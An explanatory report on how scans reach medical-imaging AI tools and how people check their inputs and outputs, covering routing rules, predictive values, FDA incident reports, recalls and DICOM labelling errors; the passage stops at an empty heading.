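# Human checks on the inputs and outputs of AI in medical imaging

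## What route does a scan take from the scanner to the report when AI is used?

Artificial intelligence (AI) in medical imaging is software that analyses scans and gives clinicians a finding, a measurement or draft text. The images come from several kinds of equipment, called modalities: X-ray, computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and ultrasound. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading these images, normally writes the report that guides treatment, and most imaging AI is used alongside the radiologist's own reading. People make sure that the software receives a suitable image, and they judge its output before anyone acts on it.

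In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices for sale and publishes a list of those that use AI. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 devices on the list in September 2026, 1,230 (76%) of them in radiology. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a vendor's guide, the September update includes no decisions after 29 June, and the FDA compiles the list by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, so it misses devices whose summaries lack them.

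These counts of authorisations are poor evidence of use or benefit. Mesko found that 1,553 of the devices came through the 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, traced 1,357 authorised AI devices through trial registers and journals and found that only three had an evaluation of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Hospitals usually install authorised tools without a trial showing that patients fare better.

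### From the order to the archive

Suppose a 74-year-old woman falls at home and arrives confused at an emergency department. The doctor suspects intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull) and orders a head CT without contrast, the injected dye that brightens blood vessels. The hospital uses an AI tool that flags possible bleeding.

The order states the patient's identity, the examination requested and the reason for it. Ordering software can reject an empty field, and the radiographer, who operates the scanner, can query an examination that does not suit the stated reason. Neither check can detect that the doctor opened the wrong patient's record or left out an old brain operation.

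The reason for the scan also affects how the tool performs. Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, ran a commercial tool on 2,153 emergency head CTs at Geneva University Hospitals. Bleeding was present in 20.1% of the scans ordered for suspected bleeding and in 8.9% of those ordered for a suspected blocked artery. The tool found 80.6% of the bleeds in the first group and 94.1% in the second.

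In the scanner room, the radiographer asks for the patient's name and date of birth, reads the patient's wristband and selects the patient from a list on the console. This is the best moment to catch a mistaken identity because the patient is there to be checked against the record, though the check is harder if the patient is confused. The scanner then writes the selected patient's details into every image. Medical images are sent in a standard format called DICOM, and the data stored with the pictures (patient, body part, side, scanner settings) are called DICOM metadata. If the radiographer selects the wrong patient, later systems will consistently file the scan under the wrong name. This is one of several metadata errors that can also mislead the AI software.

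Next, the radiographer centres the patient's head in its holder, takes off removable metal and runs a short planning image to set the range of the scan. After the main acquisition, the radiographer checks on the console whether the images cover the whole head and whether the patient moved. A bad scan can be repeated while she is still on the table, but this exposes her to more radiation. The console cannot show whether a slight blur or an unusual setting will impair the AI model's performance, because an image can be good enough for a radiologist and still differ from those the developer used to train the model.

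A single examination is called a study. It usually contains several series, each a set of images that the scanner has reconstructed in a particular way, such as in thin slices, in thick slices, sharper for bone or smoother for brain tissue. In Geneva, Pedrini and colleagues sent the same reconstructed series to the radiologists and the software, which made the comparison between them fair. Many hospitals produce more series than any one tool can use, so somebody has to choose which ones to send it.

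The scanner sends the study to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores images and displays them to clinicians. The PACS matches the study to the order and can hold back a study whose patient number matches no order. It compares only the study's labels with the order, so a chest scan labelled as a head scan would pass if the order was for a head scan.

### From the archive to the model

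Routing uses rules or software to send images to the appropriate AI tool. A typical rule forwards a study if its metadata shows that the modality is CT, the body part is the head and the procedure code excludes contrast. Some systems also analyse the images to confirm that no contrast is present. The rules and the point at which they are applied vary between sites. The Geneva team bypassed the clinical archive and sent images directly from the CT console to the software.

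Good routing rules follow the tool's intended use, meaning the patients, images and purpose for which a regulator has authorised it. The FDA (2025) cleared Scaida BrainCT-ICH, a tool that detects bleeding, only for non-contrast head CT in adults aged 22 and above. Pettet, West and colleagues (2024) report in *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* that qER, another bleeding-detection tool, accepts patients from 18. A hospital that switched from qER to Scaida BrainCT-ICH without changing its age rule would therefore be using the new tool outside its authorisation when it scanned a 20-year-old with a head injury.

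Intended use also covers what the hospital wants the tool for. Under the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024), guidance for UK hospitals, buyers should define the clinical problem and then check that the tool's regulated purpose matches it. The people who choose the tool have to do this, because a routing rule can't.

Software next selects a series from the woman's study. It can test whether the slices are thin enough, evenly spaced and in the expected direction. These tests catch a bone reconstruction with the wrong slice thickness, but not a patient turning her head halfway through the scan. If no series passes, the tool does not run, and whether anyone is notified depends on the local set-up.

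Inference means running the trained model on the new images. In qER, as Pettet and colleagues describe it, a neural network gives each abnormality a score between 0 and 1, and the software compares that score with a fixed threshold to produce a yes or a no. A lower threshold would find more bleeds but also raise more false alarms. Radiologists in the audited service saw only the yes or no, so a scan that scored just below the threshold showed the same "no" as a plainly normal one.

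At this point the system's logs can show that the job finished, but this isn't evidence that the answer is correct. Some jobs never finish. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model*, a study of software that runs inside the CT scanner, detection completed on 432 of 435 scans. Outages can affect a larger share of scans. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* excluded 35 of 530 head CTs because the AI system was unavailable during maintenance and a suspension.

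### From the model to the bedside

The result can return by several paths. Pettet and colleagues audited a teleradiology company that reads scans remotely for hospitals across the United Kingdom. There, a positive result put a priority flag on the radiologist's worklist and added an image to the study with the suspected bleed outlined. Scaida BrainCT-ICH has no screen of its own, so it passes its finding to another company's worklist software, and the display depends on how that software and its users handle the finding. According to a summary by Innolitics, a medical-device software consultancy, NeuroICH sends a notification and a preview image to a specialist's phone, and its average time to notification was 0.37 minutes, compared with 18.3 minutes in standard care.

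Each path is a hand-off, where an image, a result or a responsibility passes from one system or person to another, and a result can go missing or mislead its reader there. The absence of a flag is especially hard to interpret because it may mean that the model found no bleeding, the tool was down or the routing rule never sent the scan. The FDA's clearance of Scaida BrainCT-ICH deals with this by making normal care the default. Unflagged scans stay in the queue, and radiologists who receive a flag must still view the full images.

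The radiologist then opens the study. This check, called output review, is the first that can combine the images, earlier scans, clinical history and AI result. It can reveal a false alarm, a missed bleed or a skull that does not match the patient's scan from last year. In a teaching hospital, two doctors may read the scan. In Geneva, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) writes a preliminary report at any hour, and a senior radiologist later verifies it.

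The evidence suggests that this human check is strong but has gaps. Pedrini and colleagues hid the software's results from the readers and treated the senior radiologist's final report as correct. Residents found 96.4% of the bleeds and the software found 84%, but the software flagged six of the 12 bleeds that residents missed. An older multi-hospital study, *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*, found a smaller difference in 4,946 scans from 2020. The software missed 12.4% of bleeds and the initial reports missed 10.9%, mostly different ones, and 85% of the bleeds that the reports missed came outside regular working hours. Both studies measured the readers and the software separately, so they cannot show what happens when a radiologist sees the flag first and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer against other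 evidence, can affect the reading.

Finally, the report reaches the emergency doctor, often with a telephone call if it describes a bleed. In that case, the doctor may call a neurosurgeon or reverse a blood-thinning drug. If a stroke is suspected and the report describes no bleeding, the patient may receive clot-dissolving treatment, which is dangerous if a bleed was missed. The doctor can compare the report with the patient's condition and question a normal report if the patient is getting worse. Few emergency doctors can read a scan as well as a radiologist, so an error that reaches this stage has a good chance of affecting care unless the patient's condition reveals it.

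### What each kind of tool leaves for the clinician

The woman's scan went to a triage tool, which changes the order in which people read scans. The radiologist still does all the diagnostic work on every scan, flagged or not. If the tool is wrong, the main harm is delay, because a false alarm moves a healthy patient ahead of a sick one and a miss leaves a bleeding patient at her ordinary place in the queue.

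Detection tools mark where an abnormality may be. One example is qXR-Detect for chest X-rays, which has FDA clearance, according to a February 2026 report by the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The radiologist has to judge each mark and also search the rest of the image for any abnormality the tool missed. Detection and triage can overlap in practice, since qER both flagged the scan and outlined the suspected bleed.

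A diagnostic tool goes further and states which disease is present, or how likely or severe it is. The clinician has to weigh that answer against the history and other tests. With a few products, no clinician reads the image. According to IntuitionLabs, the first autonomous diagnostic system was LumineticsCore, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease.

In June, the FDA (2026) cleared a measurement tool called Brainomix 360 Hyperdensity, which outlines dense areas on a head CT and calculates their volume. Fresh blood and calcium are both dense on CT, so the physician has to decide what each area is, and also whether the outline follows its edge. In the manufacturer's study, the tool's volumes differed from those of trained radiologists by less than 7.5 millilitres on average, even at the upper end of the statistical uncertainty. According to the FDA's summary, a user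 can remove a wrongly outlined area in the product's own viewer, but the PACS keeps the original version.

Newer report-drafting tools may use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. The radiologist has to check every sentence of the draft against the images and then consider what the draft leaves out, which may take as much attention as writing the report. As of September 2026, Mesko found no device on the FDA's list that uses generative AI or a large language model. Regulation is still unsettled. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August and invited comments until 19 October.

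### How often a flag is right

Three measures describe the accuracy of a tool that answers yes or no. Sensitivity is the share of scans with bleeding that the tool flags. Specificity is the share of scans without bleeding that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged scans that contain bleeding, and it matters most to a radiologist looking at a flagged scan.

If a tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% checks 1,000 head CTs, 50 of them with bleeding, it will flag 45 of those 50 (90%). It will also wrongly flag about 48 of the other 950 (5%).

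| | Bleeding | No bleeding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 48 | 93 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 902 | 907 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is 45 out of 93, or 48%, so more than half of the flags are false alarms, even though both headline figures sound high. Scans without bleeding outnumber scans with bleeding by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many flags. The five missed bleeds are among the 907 unflagged scans. A radiologist who agreed with every unflagged result would be right on 99.4% of them but miss all five bleeds.

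With the same sensitivity and specificity but 200 bleeds in 1,000 scans, the tool would produce 180 true flags and 40 false ones, a positive predictive value of 82%. With ten bleeds in 1,000 scans, the value would be about 15%. Because it depends on how common bleeds are among the patients scanned as well as on the tool, a hospital cannot assume that the figure in a brochure applies to its own patients.

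Published results show the same effect. The table combines studies from the woman's route with *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, a 2026 evaluation of 2,960 head CTs. The predictive values for that evaluation and for the FDA's test set are calculated from their other figures.

| Source | Scans | With bleeding | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
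|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedrini and colleagues | 2,153 | 15.4% | 84.0% | 94.4% | 73.2% |
| Pettet and colleagues | 1,315 | 8.5% | 85.7% | 94.3% | 58.2% |
| *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* | 432 | 12.0% | 98.1% | 89.7% | 56.7% |
| *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* | 2,960 | 10.6% | 93.6% | 96.2% | 74.4% |
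| FDA, Scaida BrainCT-ICH | 294 | 63.9% | 86.7% | 88.7% | 93% |

The Geneva and UK tools have almost the same sensitivity and specificity, but their positive predictive values (the share of flagged scans that contain bleeding) were 73% and 58%. The difference is mainly because bleeding was nearly twice as common in Geneva. Bleeding was even more common in the Scaida test set, where almost two thirds of scans contained it, far more than an emergency department would see. If only 5% of scans contained bleeding, the Scaida tool's positive predictive value would fall from 93% to about 29%.

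These figures also depend on whose reading counts as correct. Pettet and colleagues had a single radiologist audit each scan, looking first at the images and then at the AI result, so they described agreement with radiologists instead of sensitivity and specificity. Final reports can also be wrong. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, a study of head CTs after injury, experts who re-read the scans overturned three final reports, and the software had been right about all three.

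### A fit image and a right answer

In practice, a wrong flag can come from a bad image or from the tool's error on a good one. An input check, done by a person or by software before anyone uses the result, assesses whether the image was suitable for the tool, while output review assesses whether the answer was right.

In the UK audit, Pettet and colleagues counted 69 false alarms. Patient movement accounted for 21, the largest group, and the manufacturer already warns that qER may be inaccurate on scans with artefacts, post-operative defects or metal implants. Better screening of the images might have prevented many of those 21, but it would have done little about the 15 false alarms from dense tumours or the 14 from calcified structures. In those cases the software mistook one bright object for another, on scans that may have been technically sound.

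Most of the misses in Geneva were of that second sort. Many were layers of blood, two to five millimetres thick, along the folds of membrane that divide the brain. Pedrini and colleagues compared their results with those from hospitals with other scanners and concluded that the software caused the misses, not the equipment or the slice thickness. An input check would rightly have let such scans through.

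An AI tool can also give the right answer on an unsuitable image. One of the two detections that the UK auditors singled out as particularly good was a bleed in a surgical cavity on a scan with motion artefact, so two of the manufacturer's warnings applied. That success is weak grounds for trusting the tool on the next scan of the same kind. A hospital that records only whether the answer was right would count this case as a success and would not learn how often it sends the tool unsuitable images.

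The remedies also differ. If the image is unfit, staff can repeat the scan, choose another series or disregard the tool's result. If the image is fit but the tool's answer is wrong, the radiologist has to overrule it, and the hospital may need a different threshold or product if the error recurs. When a tool notifies a specialist within half a minute, the alert can arrive before a radiologist has opened the study. Until then, the only checks on the image are the radiographer's glance at the console and any tests in the routing rules.

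## What do incident reports show about where AI imaging goes wrong?

The FDA's Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database (MAUDE) collects US reports of problems with medical devices, including scanners and AI tools. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must file a report within 30 days of learning that a moderate- or high-risk device may have contributed to a death or injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could. Clinicians and patients can also report voluntarily. MAUDE is the fullest public record of problems with AI devices in use, but most of its reports on these devices describe ordinary equipment faults, and very few describe an unsuitable image reaching an algorithm.

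### How researchers classified 266 reports

MAUDE has no field that marks a device as using AI, so one group of researchers compiled a list of 508 devices that earlier publications had described as using machine learning, the technique behind most current AI. They searched MAUDE for reports on those devices from January 2015 to October 2021 and kept only devices whose FDA documents or marketing confirmed that they used machine learning. This left 266 events involving 25 devices, and about four fifths of the events involved devices that work on images. Manufacturers filed 241 of the reports. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites these events as evidence that AI devices are involved in real incidents, but not as evidence of how often this happens.

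Two of the researchers read each report independently, and a third helped settle disagreements. They assigned each event one main cause, usually the one the reporter had named, and sorted the causes into device problems and use problems. They also recorded whether the problem arose in the device's input data, processing or output, in what the user entered, or in the purpose for which someone used the device.

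Most events (175) were hazards, meaning they could have harmed someone in other circumstances. Another 43 did harm someone, and in 11 a user stepped in before harm occurred, for instance by spotting an overdose of radiation or insulin. The remaining 37 disrupted care, had no consequences or were complaints. More than half of the harmful events (23) exposed patients to extra X-rays, mostly because a scan had failed and staff had to repeat it.

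### What the 82% counts

Problems with data entering the device contributed to 218 of the 266 events (82%). In 203 of those 218 events, the device captured no data at all, rather than the wrong data, so there was no image for an algorithm to misread. The causes were mostly mechanical: scanner arms moved without a command, compression plates came loose, parts overheated and machines failed to switch on.

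Only 15 events involved errors in data the device had captured. Three of those came from patient monitors measuring blood oxygen, so at most 12 reports, less than 5% of the total, concerned a faulty image. The published examples include artefacts, images with parts cut off, and known lesions that barely showed. Staff usually fixed the fault by recalibrating the machine, replacing a part or restarting the system. None of the examples involves a scan of the wrong patient.

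A single model of mammography machine also accounts for 184 of the 266 events. Without it, the share of events with input problems could be as low as 41% (34 of 82). The machine counts as an AI device because its software uses machine learning, even if the part that broke was a plate or a motor. Such machines are common. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, an analysis of the FDA's list up to 2026, classes 399 of the 1,614 entries as imaging systems, such as CT and ultrasound scanners, in which AI typically reduces noise or helps position the patient.

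Algorithm errors were the main cause of 25 events. One involved software that uses a heart CT to estimate how much a narrowed artery restricts blood flow. For a patient who had just had a heart attack, it gave values of 0.83 and 0.92 for two arteries, which indicated no significant restriction. A second analysis gave less than 0.50 for the first artery and 0.74 for the second, and the patient needed an emergency procedure. It is unclear whether the first result affected the patient's care or why the two analyses differed, so the cause could have been a poor image or a mistake in analyzing a good one.

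### When the user makes the error

Only 18 of the 266 events (7%) were use problems, but 10 of those 18 (56%) harmed a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 device problems (13%). A reported use problem was therefore 4.2 times as likely to involve harm (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). Device problems still accounted for most of the harm because they were reported far more often.

The reporting rules probably exaggerate the gap. A manufacturer may have to report a broken compression plate even if it injured nobody, because the plate malfunctioned. But if a user chooses a wrong setting and nobody is injured, nothing has malfunctioned, and the user may never report it. Harmless use errors are therefore more likely to be missing from the database than harmless breakdowns. The figure is also weak evidence about radiologists who misuse an AI result. Seven of the 18 events involved using a device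 against its instructions, but all seven concerned home heart monitors or insulin software.

The imaging cases are few, but two show how a user's error can get past later checks. In the first, a patient had acute mitral valve insufficiency, a sudden backward leak through one of the heart's valves. Doppler ultrasound, which shows moving blood, did not reveal it. The user had created their own scanner settings instead of using the manufacturer's, and the signals that would have indicated the leak did not appear. Treatment was delayed and the patient died, though nobody knows how much the delay contributed.

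Output review would have been a weak defence here because the stored images showed no sign of a leak, so the valve would have looked healthy to a second clinician. The patient's symptoms might have raised doubts, but the surest check was to compare the scanner's settings with the recommended ones before or during the examination.

In the second case, a user of radiotherapy planning software accidentally clicked the wrong function and moved the treatment target. The user was working from home during the COVID-19 pandemic, apparently on a laptop with a small screen. Someone then reviewed and approved the plan without noticing the error. The first treatment went to the wrong place, although the report mentions no adverse consequences for the patient.

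This time a person checked the plan after the error and missed it. We don't know how the reviewer examined the plan. A misplaced target can look plausible on its own, so a reviewer would be more likely to catch it by comparing the plan with the original scan or the previous version. Software could help by highlighting any change to the target since the last save.

Manufacturers often attributed such events to use error, a label that can also affect who is legally responsible, and some added that the device had not contributed. In two reports, one maker of radiotherapy planning software maintained that its product had worked as designed but said it would consider changes to make similar mistakes less likely.

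### The warning about stroke software

The FDA has also warned that clinicians may misunderstand what some imaging AI is for. Its 2022 letter to healthcare providers, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, covers triage tools that look for a blocked large artery in the brain, a common cause of stroke. Information from real-world use suggested that some providers might not know these tools only reorder the reading queue. The FDA warned that misuse could lead to a missed diagnosis, injury or death.

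The main danger is that a doctor takes the absence of a flag as proof that no artery is blocked. The software cannot rule out a blockage. Some products examine only certain arteries, so they can work as specified and still miss a blockage in another artery. In a letter, the FDA told providers to check which arteries their product covers and to have an imaging physician read every scan, flagged or not. It updated the letter in July 2023 with a study of how such tools perform in practice, but did not change its advice.

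None of the 266 MAUDE events involved this kind of software, although the researchers searched for known stroke tools. The FDA still had reason for concern, so a lack of reports is poor evidence that clinicians are using a tool properly.

### Reports and recalls since 2021

Larger collections of reports have not given a much clearer view of imaging. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two non-imaging products, one that identifies microbes and one that measures blood glucose, account for 594 of the reports. The paper's text attributes more than 98% of reports to fewer than five devices, which conflicts with its own breakdown, where the four largest product categories account for 82%. Both figures show that reports are heavily concentrated.

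*Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports and classified 108 (25%) as potentially related to AI. Another 148 (35%) contained too little information to tell.

In a later review, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026), Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 on devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them, about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

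One of the reports concerned Sonio Detect, which helps clinicians analyse fetal ultrasound images. The person who filed it alleged that the algorithm was faulty and labelled fetal structures as the wrong body parts, but did not mention any harm to a patient. Samsung Medison, which owns the product, told Reuters that the report "does not indicate any safety issue" and that the FDA had not asked for any action.

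Neither side's statement establishes what happened. A wrong label could come from the model, or from an image taken at an angle that the model could not handle. Someone evidently noticed the labels, which suggests that a human check worked at least once. The report cannot show how many wrong labels other users accepted, or whether any of them affected a diagnosis.

Recalls give stronger evidence of a fault because the manufacturer has decided to act. A recall can mean correcting a product as well as removing it, so a software recall may only involve an update. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) found 113 recalls among 691 devices, and software problems caused 85 of the recalls. Some of these faults could make systems lose scans, send them to multiple patients' records, flip images left to right, or bring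 up another patient's images when a clinician compared scans.

The last two faults are hard for a radiologist to catch. A flipped chest image may stand out because the heart appears on the wrong side, but a flipped brain image is harder to notice because the two halves of the brain look much alike. Comparing the new scan with an old one is a good way to spot a flipped or misfiled image, but it fails if the system has brought up someone else's old scan. The recall summaries describe what could go wrong but do not give the number of patients affected.

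Many faults emerge soon after a product goes on sale. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of clearance. That is about twice the proportion for all devices cleared through the 510(k) pathway. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for factors such as specialty and type of company. This association does not prove that more testing would have prevented the recalls.

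The FDA may also have less capacity to find such faults before clearance. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in a unit that assessed imaging software left or lost their jobs in early 2025. A spokesperson for the US health department said the FDA still applies the same rigorous standards.

Two further studies seem to disagree about how much users' errors matter. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined the root causes of 162 recalls and found that use error caused only two. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combined MAUDE reports with safety notices from 18 European countries and found that usage problems were the most common type among recalled devices,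 affecting 12 of 43.

| Study | Devices studied | Recalls | Most common category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 113, involving 40 devices | Software problems (75% of recalls) |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 182, involving 60 devices | Diagnostic or measurement errors (60% of recalls) |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | 162 | Software design (42% of recalls) |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 devices recalled | Usage problems (28% of recalled devices) |

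The two studies disagree largely because they used different methods. Chen and colleagues used the official cause of each recall, which comes mainly from the manufacturer's investigation. Recalls address faults in the product, so use error is unlikely to appear often as an official cause. Ren and colleagues checked whether anyone had ever reported a usage problem with the device, even if the recall was for something else. They estimated that devices with such reports were recalled at 3.3 times the rate of others, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.97 to 10.71, so the true difference could be anything from none to very large.

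### What the reports cannot show

MAUDE reports cannot show how often a device fails, because the database does not record how often each device is used. Reuters found reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events with TruDi, a system that guides surgeons' instruments during sinus operations, after its maker added AI in 2021, compared with eight in the roughly three years before. The increase could reflect a worse product, more operations or more diligent reporting. TruDi's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury. Babic and colleagues similarly caution that the products with the most reports in their data may come from makers who are more careful about reporting.

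Causes are also difficult to establish. All 943 reports that Babic and colleagues studied lacked the location of the event, and 73% lacked information on whether the reporter was a health professional. Two reports recorded a death, but neither linked it to the device. Manufacturers and reporters may disagree about what happened. Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one, blaming some of the others on how data were displayed.

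Even a well-documented fault may be in a software version that hospitals no longer use. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received version updates. Unless a report includes the software version, a hospital cannot tell whether the fault still applies to its system.

The most serious gap in incident reports is the errors that nobody reports. According to *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, staff may fail to connect an incident with a device, may not know how to report it, or may work where reporting is not the custom. AI errors may also go unreported because a wrong answer is often not a malfunction. A tool that misses some bleeds may be performing as its maker said it would, so a radiologist who finds one of them has little reason to file a report. In the Geneva study of head CTs, the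 software missed 16% of the bleeds, or about 53 in a sample of 2,153 scans. That is roughly twice the number of algorithm errors among the 266 events from the whole MAUDE database over almost seven years.

If the AI misses a bleed and the radiologist does too, there may be nothing to report until the patient gets worse, and even then the hospital may attribute the miss to a reading error. Measuring how often clinicians overlook the AI's mistakes requires experiments in which researchers know the right answer in advance. Input errors can also go unreported. If a scan filed under the wrong patient's name produces a plausible normal result, nothing obvious would prompt the software or the person reading the scan to check it again.

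## How does the wrong image reach an AI tool, and what does the tool do with it?

The evidence that an image is wrong may be in the DICOM metadata, in the pixels (the picture itself) or only in the patient's history. A typical routing rule reads only the metadata, so it passes any image whose metadata looks normal. The table gives an example of each main input error and shows where the evidence would be.

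| Input error | Example | Where the sign is |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | The radiographer selects the previous patient's name | The history, or a comparison with earlier scans |
| Wrong modality | A head MRI goes to a head CT tool | Metadata and pixels |
| Wrong body part | An abdominal X-ray carries the label "chest" | Pixels |
| Wrong side | A left hand carries the label "right" | Pixels, if a side marker is visible; otherwise the history |
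| Wrong view | A side-on chest X-ray goes to a tool for frontal views | Pixels; metadata if it records the view correctly |
| Wrong series | A lung tool receives thick slices instead of thin ones | Metadata and pixels |
| Wrong contrast phase | A tool for non-contrast head CT receives a scan with contrast | Pixels; metadata if staff recorded the injection |
| Wrong age group | A 15-year-old's head CT goes to a tool for adults | Metadata (date of birth) |
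| Incomplete coverage | The top slices of a head CT disappear during transfer | Pixels; metadata if it gives slice positions |
| Poor quality | The patient moves during the scan | Pixels |
| Missing earlier scans | A lung nodule seems new because last year's CT is at another hospital | The history |

The hardest errors to catch are a scan recorded under the wrong patient's name and a missing earlier scan, because the new image itself can be faultless. If the radiographer picks the wrong name, the file would still pass a metadata audit as complete. A clinician may notice the mistake if, for example, the scan shows a gallbladder and the patient has had theirs removed.

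A mirrored left hand looks like a right one, so radiographers place a lead letter, L or R, beside the limb, where it shows up in the X-ray. Without that marker, the image alone may not show which side of the body it is. Filice and Frantz (2019) warn in *Effectiveness of Deep Learning Algorithms to Determine Laterality in Radiographs* that a wrong side label can also bring up the wrong earlier scan, because the PACS typically uses the label to choose images for comparison. A radiologist could then compare today's left knee with last year's right knee.

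Other errors turn up when someone checks a large collection. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports* reports finding a few pelvic and abdominal X-rays among the supposed chest images. The database retains chest images that cut off part of the normal anatomy. In radiotherapy, *Early detection of potential errors during patient treatment planning* describes scans that arrived in the planning software with a slice missing, for instance after a faulty transfer from the CT console. The missing slice made outlines of tumours or organs in that region incomplete or misleading.

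### How the metadata goes wrong

Many metadata errors start with the protocol, a preset group of scanner settings for a particular examination. Iancu, Bauer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large-Scale Integration of DICOM Metadata into HL7-FHIR for Medical Research* that staff may choose a protocol designed for another body part because it gives a better picture of the patient. The scanner can then record the protocol's body part instead of the one in the picture. They cite an older study by Gueld and colleagues in which typical errors were chest images labeled "abdomen" or "head".

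An entry can also be true but too narrow. *Body Part Regression for CT Images* (2021) compared CT scans' labels with the anatomy that software recognised in them, and found that one scan labelled "KIDNEY" needed a fuller description. A rule that selects scans labelled as abdominal would skip it, even if it showed the whole abdomen.

Hospitals also word the series description in their own ways. This short text field often gives the type of MRI sequence, the plane or the contrast phase, but one hospital might write "T1 post" and another "T1 + C" for the same kind of contrast scan. *Revisiting Integration of Image and Metadata for DICOM Series Classification* (2026) calls the field "inherently unreliable". A rule that searches for one hospital's wording may find nothing at another hospital, or at the same one after somebody renames a protocol.

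Even the official vocabulary changes. Iancu and colleagues note that "LEG" was a valid body part in DICOM until version 2022d, but later versions replaced it with "LOWERLEG". A scanner update could therefore break a rule that looks for "LEG", even if radiographers work exactly as before. Metadata also varies by manufacturer. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) found that the four makers of breast X-ray machines used in the UK each stored their image-processing settings in a different place.

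According to *The Importance of Body Part Labeling to Enable Enterprise Imaging*, DICOM's familiar body-part field began as a short list of capitalised words for X-rays, and the standard now also has a more precise field that takes codes from a medical terminology. The coded field only helps if scanners and staff fill it in, and they have had little reason to. *Medical Image Data and Datasets in the Era of Machine Learning* points out that wrong or blank fields usually do not interfere with viewing the images. A radiologist can see that an image shows a knee without reading the label, but hospitals now depend on these fields to route images to AI tools.

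### How often labels are missing or wrong

Filice and Frantz measured how often the side was missing or wrong in the metadata of X-rays from MedStar Georgetown University Hospital in Washington. Their sample covered nine paired body parts, such as ankles, hands and shoulders. A medical student and then a radiologist checked every image against its lead marker. Of 4,619 examinations, 694 had no side in the metadata and 23 had the wrong side. Filice and Frantz also say that up to half of the roughly 500,000 X-rays their practice takes each year lack a properly encoded side, but that figure does not come from the sample.

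Iancu and colleagues had a much larger sample, 151,090 studies from two departments of University Hospital Erlangen in 2022, but they checked only whether fields were empty, not whether the entries matched the images. *Building RadiologyNET*, which describes the preparation of a large image archive for machine learning, also reports how often the body-part field was empty.

Chest X-rays have a similar problem with the view. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) compared series descriptions with the actual views while testing quality-control software on research collections from seven countries.

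| Source | Label and images | Missing | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filice and Frantz | Side, 4,619 examinations of paired body parts | 15% | 0.5% |
| Iancu and colleagues | Body part, all series from imaging equipment | 24% | Not measured |
| Iancu and colleagues | Side, series of hands, feet, ankles, shoulders and knees | 46% (knees) to 88% (hands) | Not measured |
| *Building RadiologyNET* | Body part, hospital archive | 59.4% | Not given |
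| Selby and colleagues | View, 22,274 chest X-rays | 43.5% | 2.9% of those with a view (side-on images described as frontal) |

Missing labels are far more common than wrong ones in these samples, and the rates vary too much between hospitals to replace a local count. But at the rate in Washington, a hospital that X-rays 50,000 limbs a year would label about 250 of them with the wrong side. Wrong labels are also harder to notice than missing ones because they look the same as correct labels.

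In a 2002 study, Gueld and colleagues found a much higher error rate. *Deep Semi-Supervised Algorithm for Learning Cluster-Oriented Representations of Medical Images* reports that they sorted images from four modalities by their DICOM fields and got 15.5% wrong, though in a relatively small sample. Scanners and hospital software have changed a great deal since then, so this figure is a weak guide to current practice.

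Software that rewrites the labels can reduce the problem but adds its own errors. In *Evaluation of standardized DICOM labels assigned by a hybrid AI tool*, the software gave the correct body part for 36 of 41 head CT studies and failed to label one non-contrast study correctly.

### How a routing rule fails

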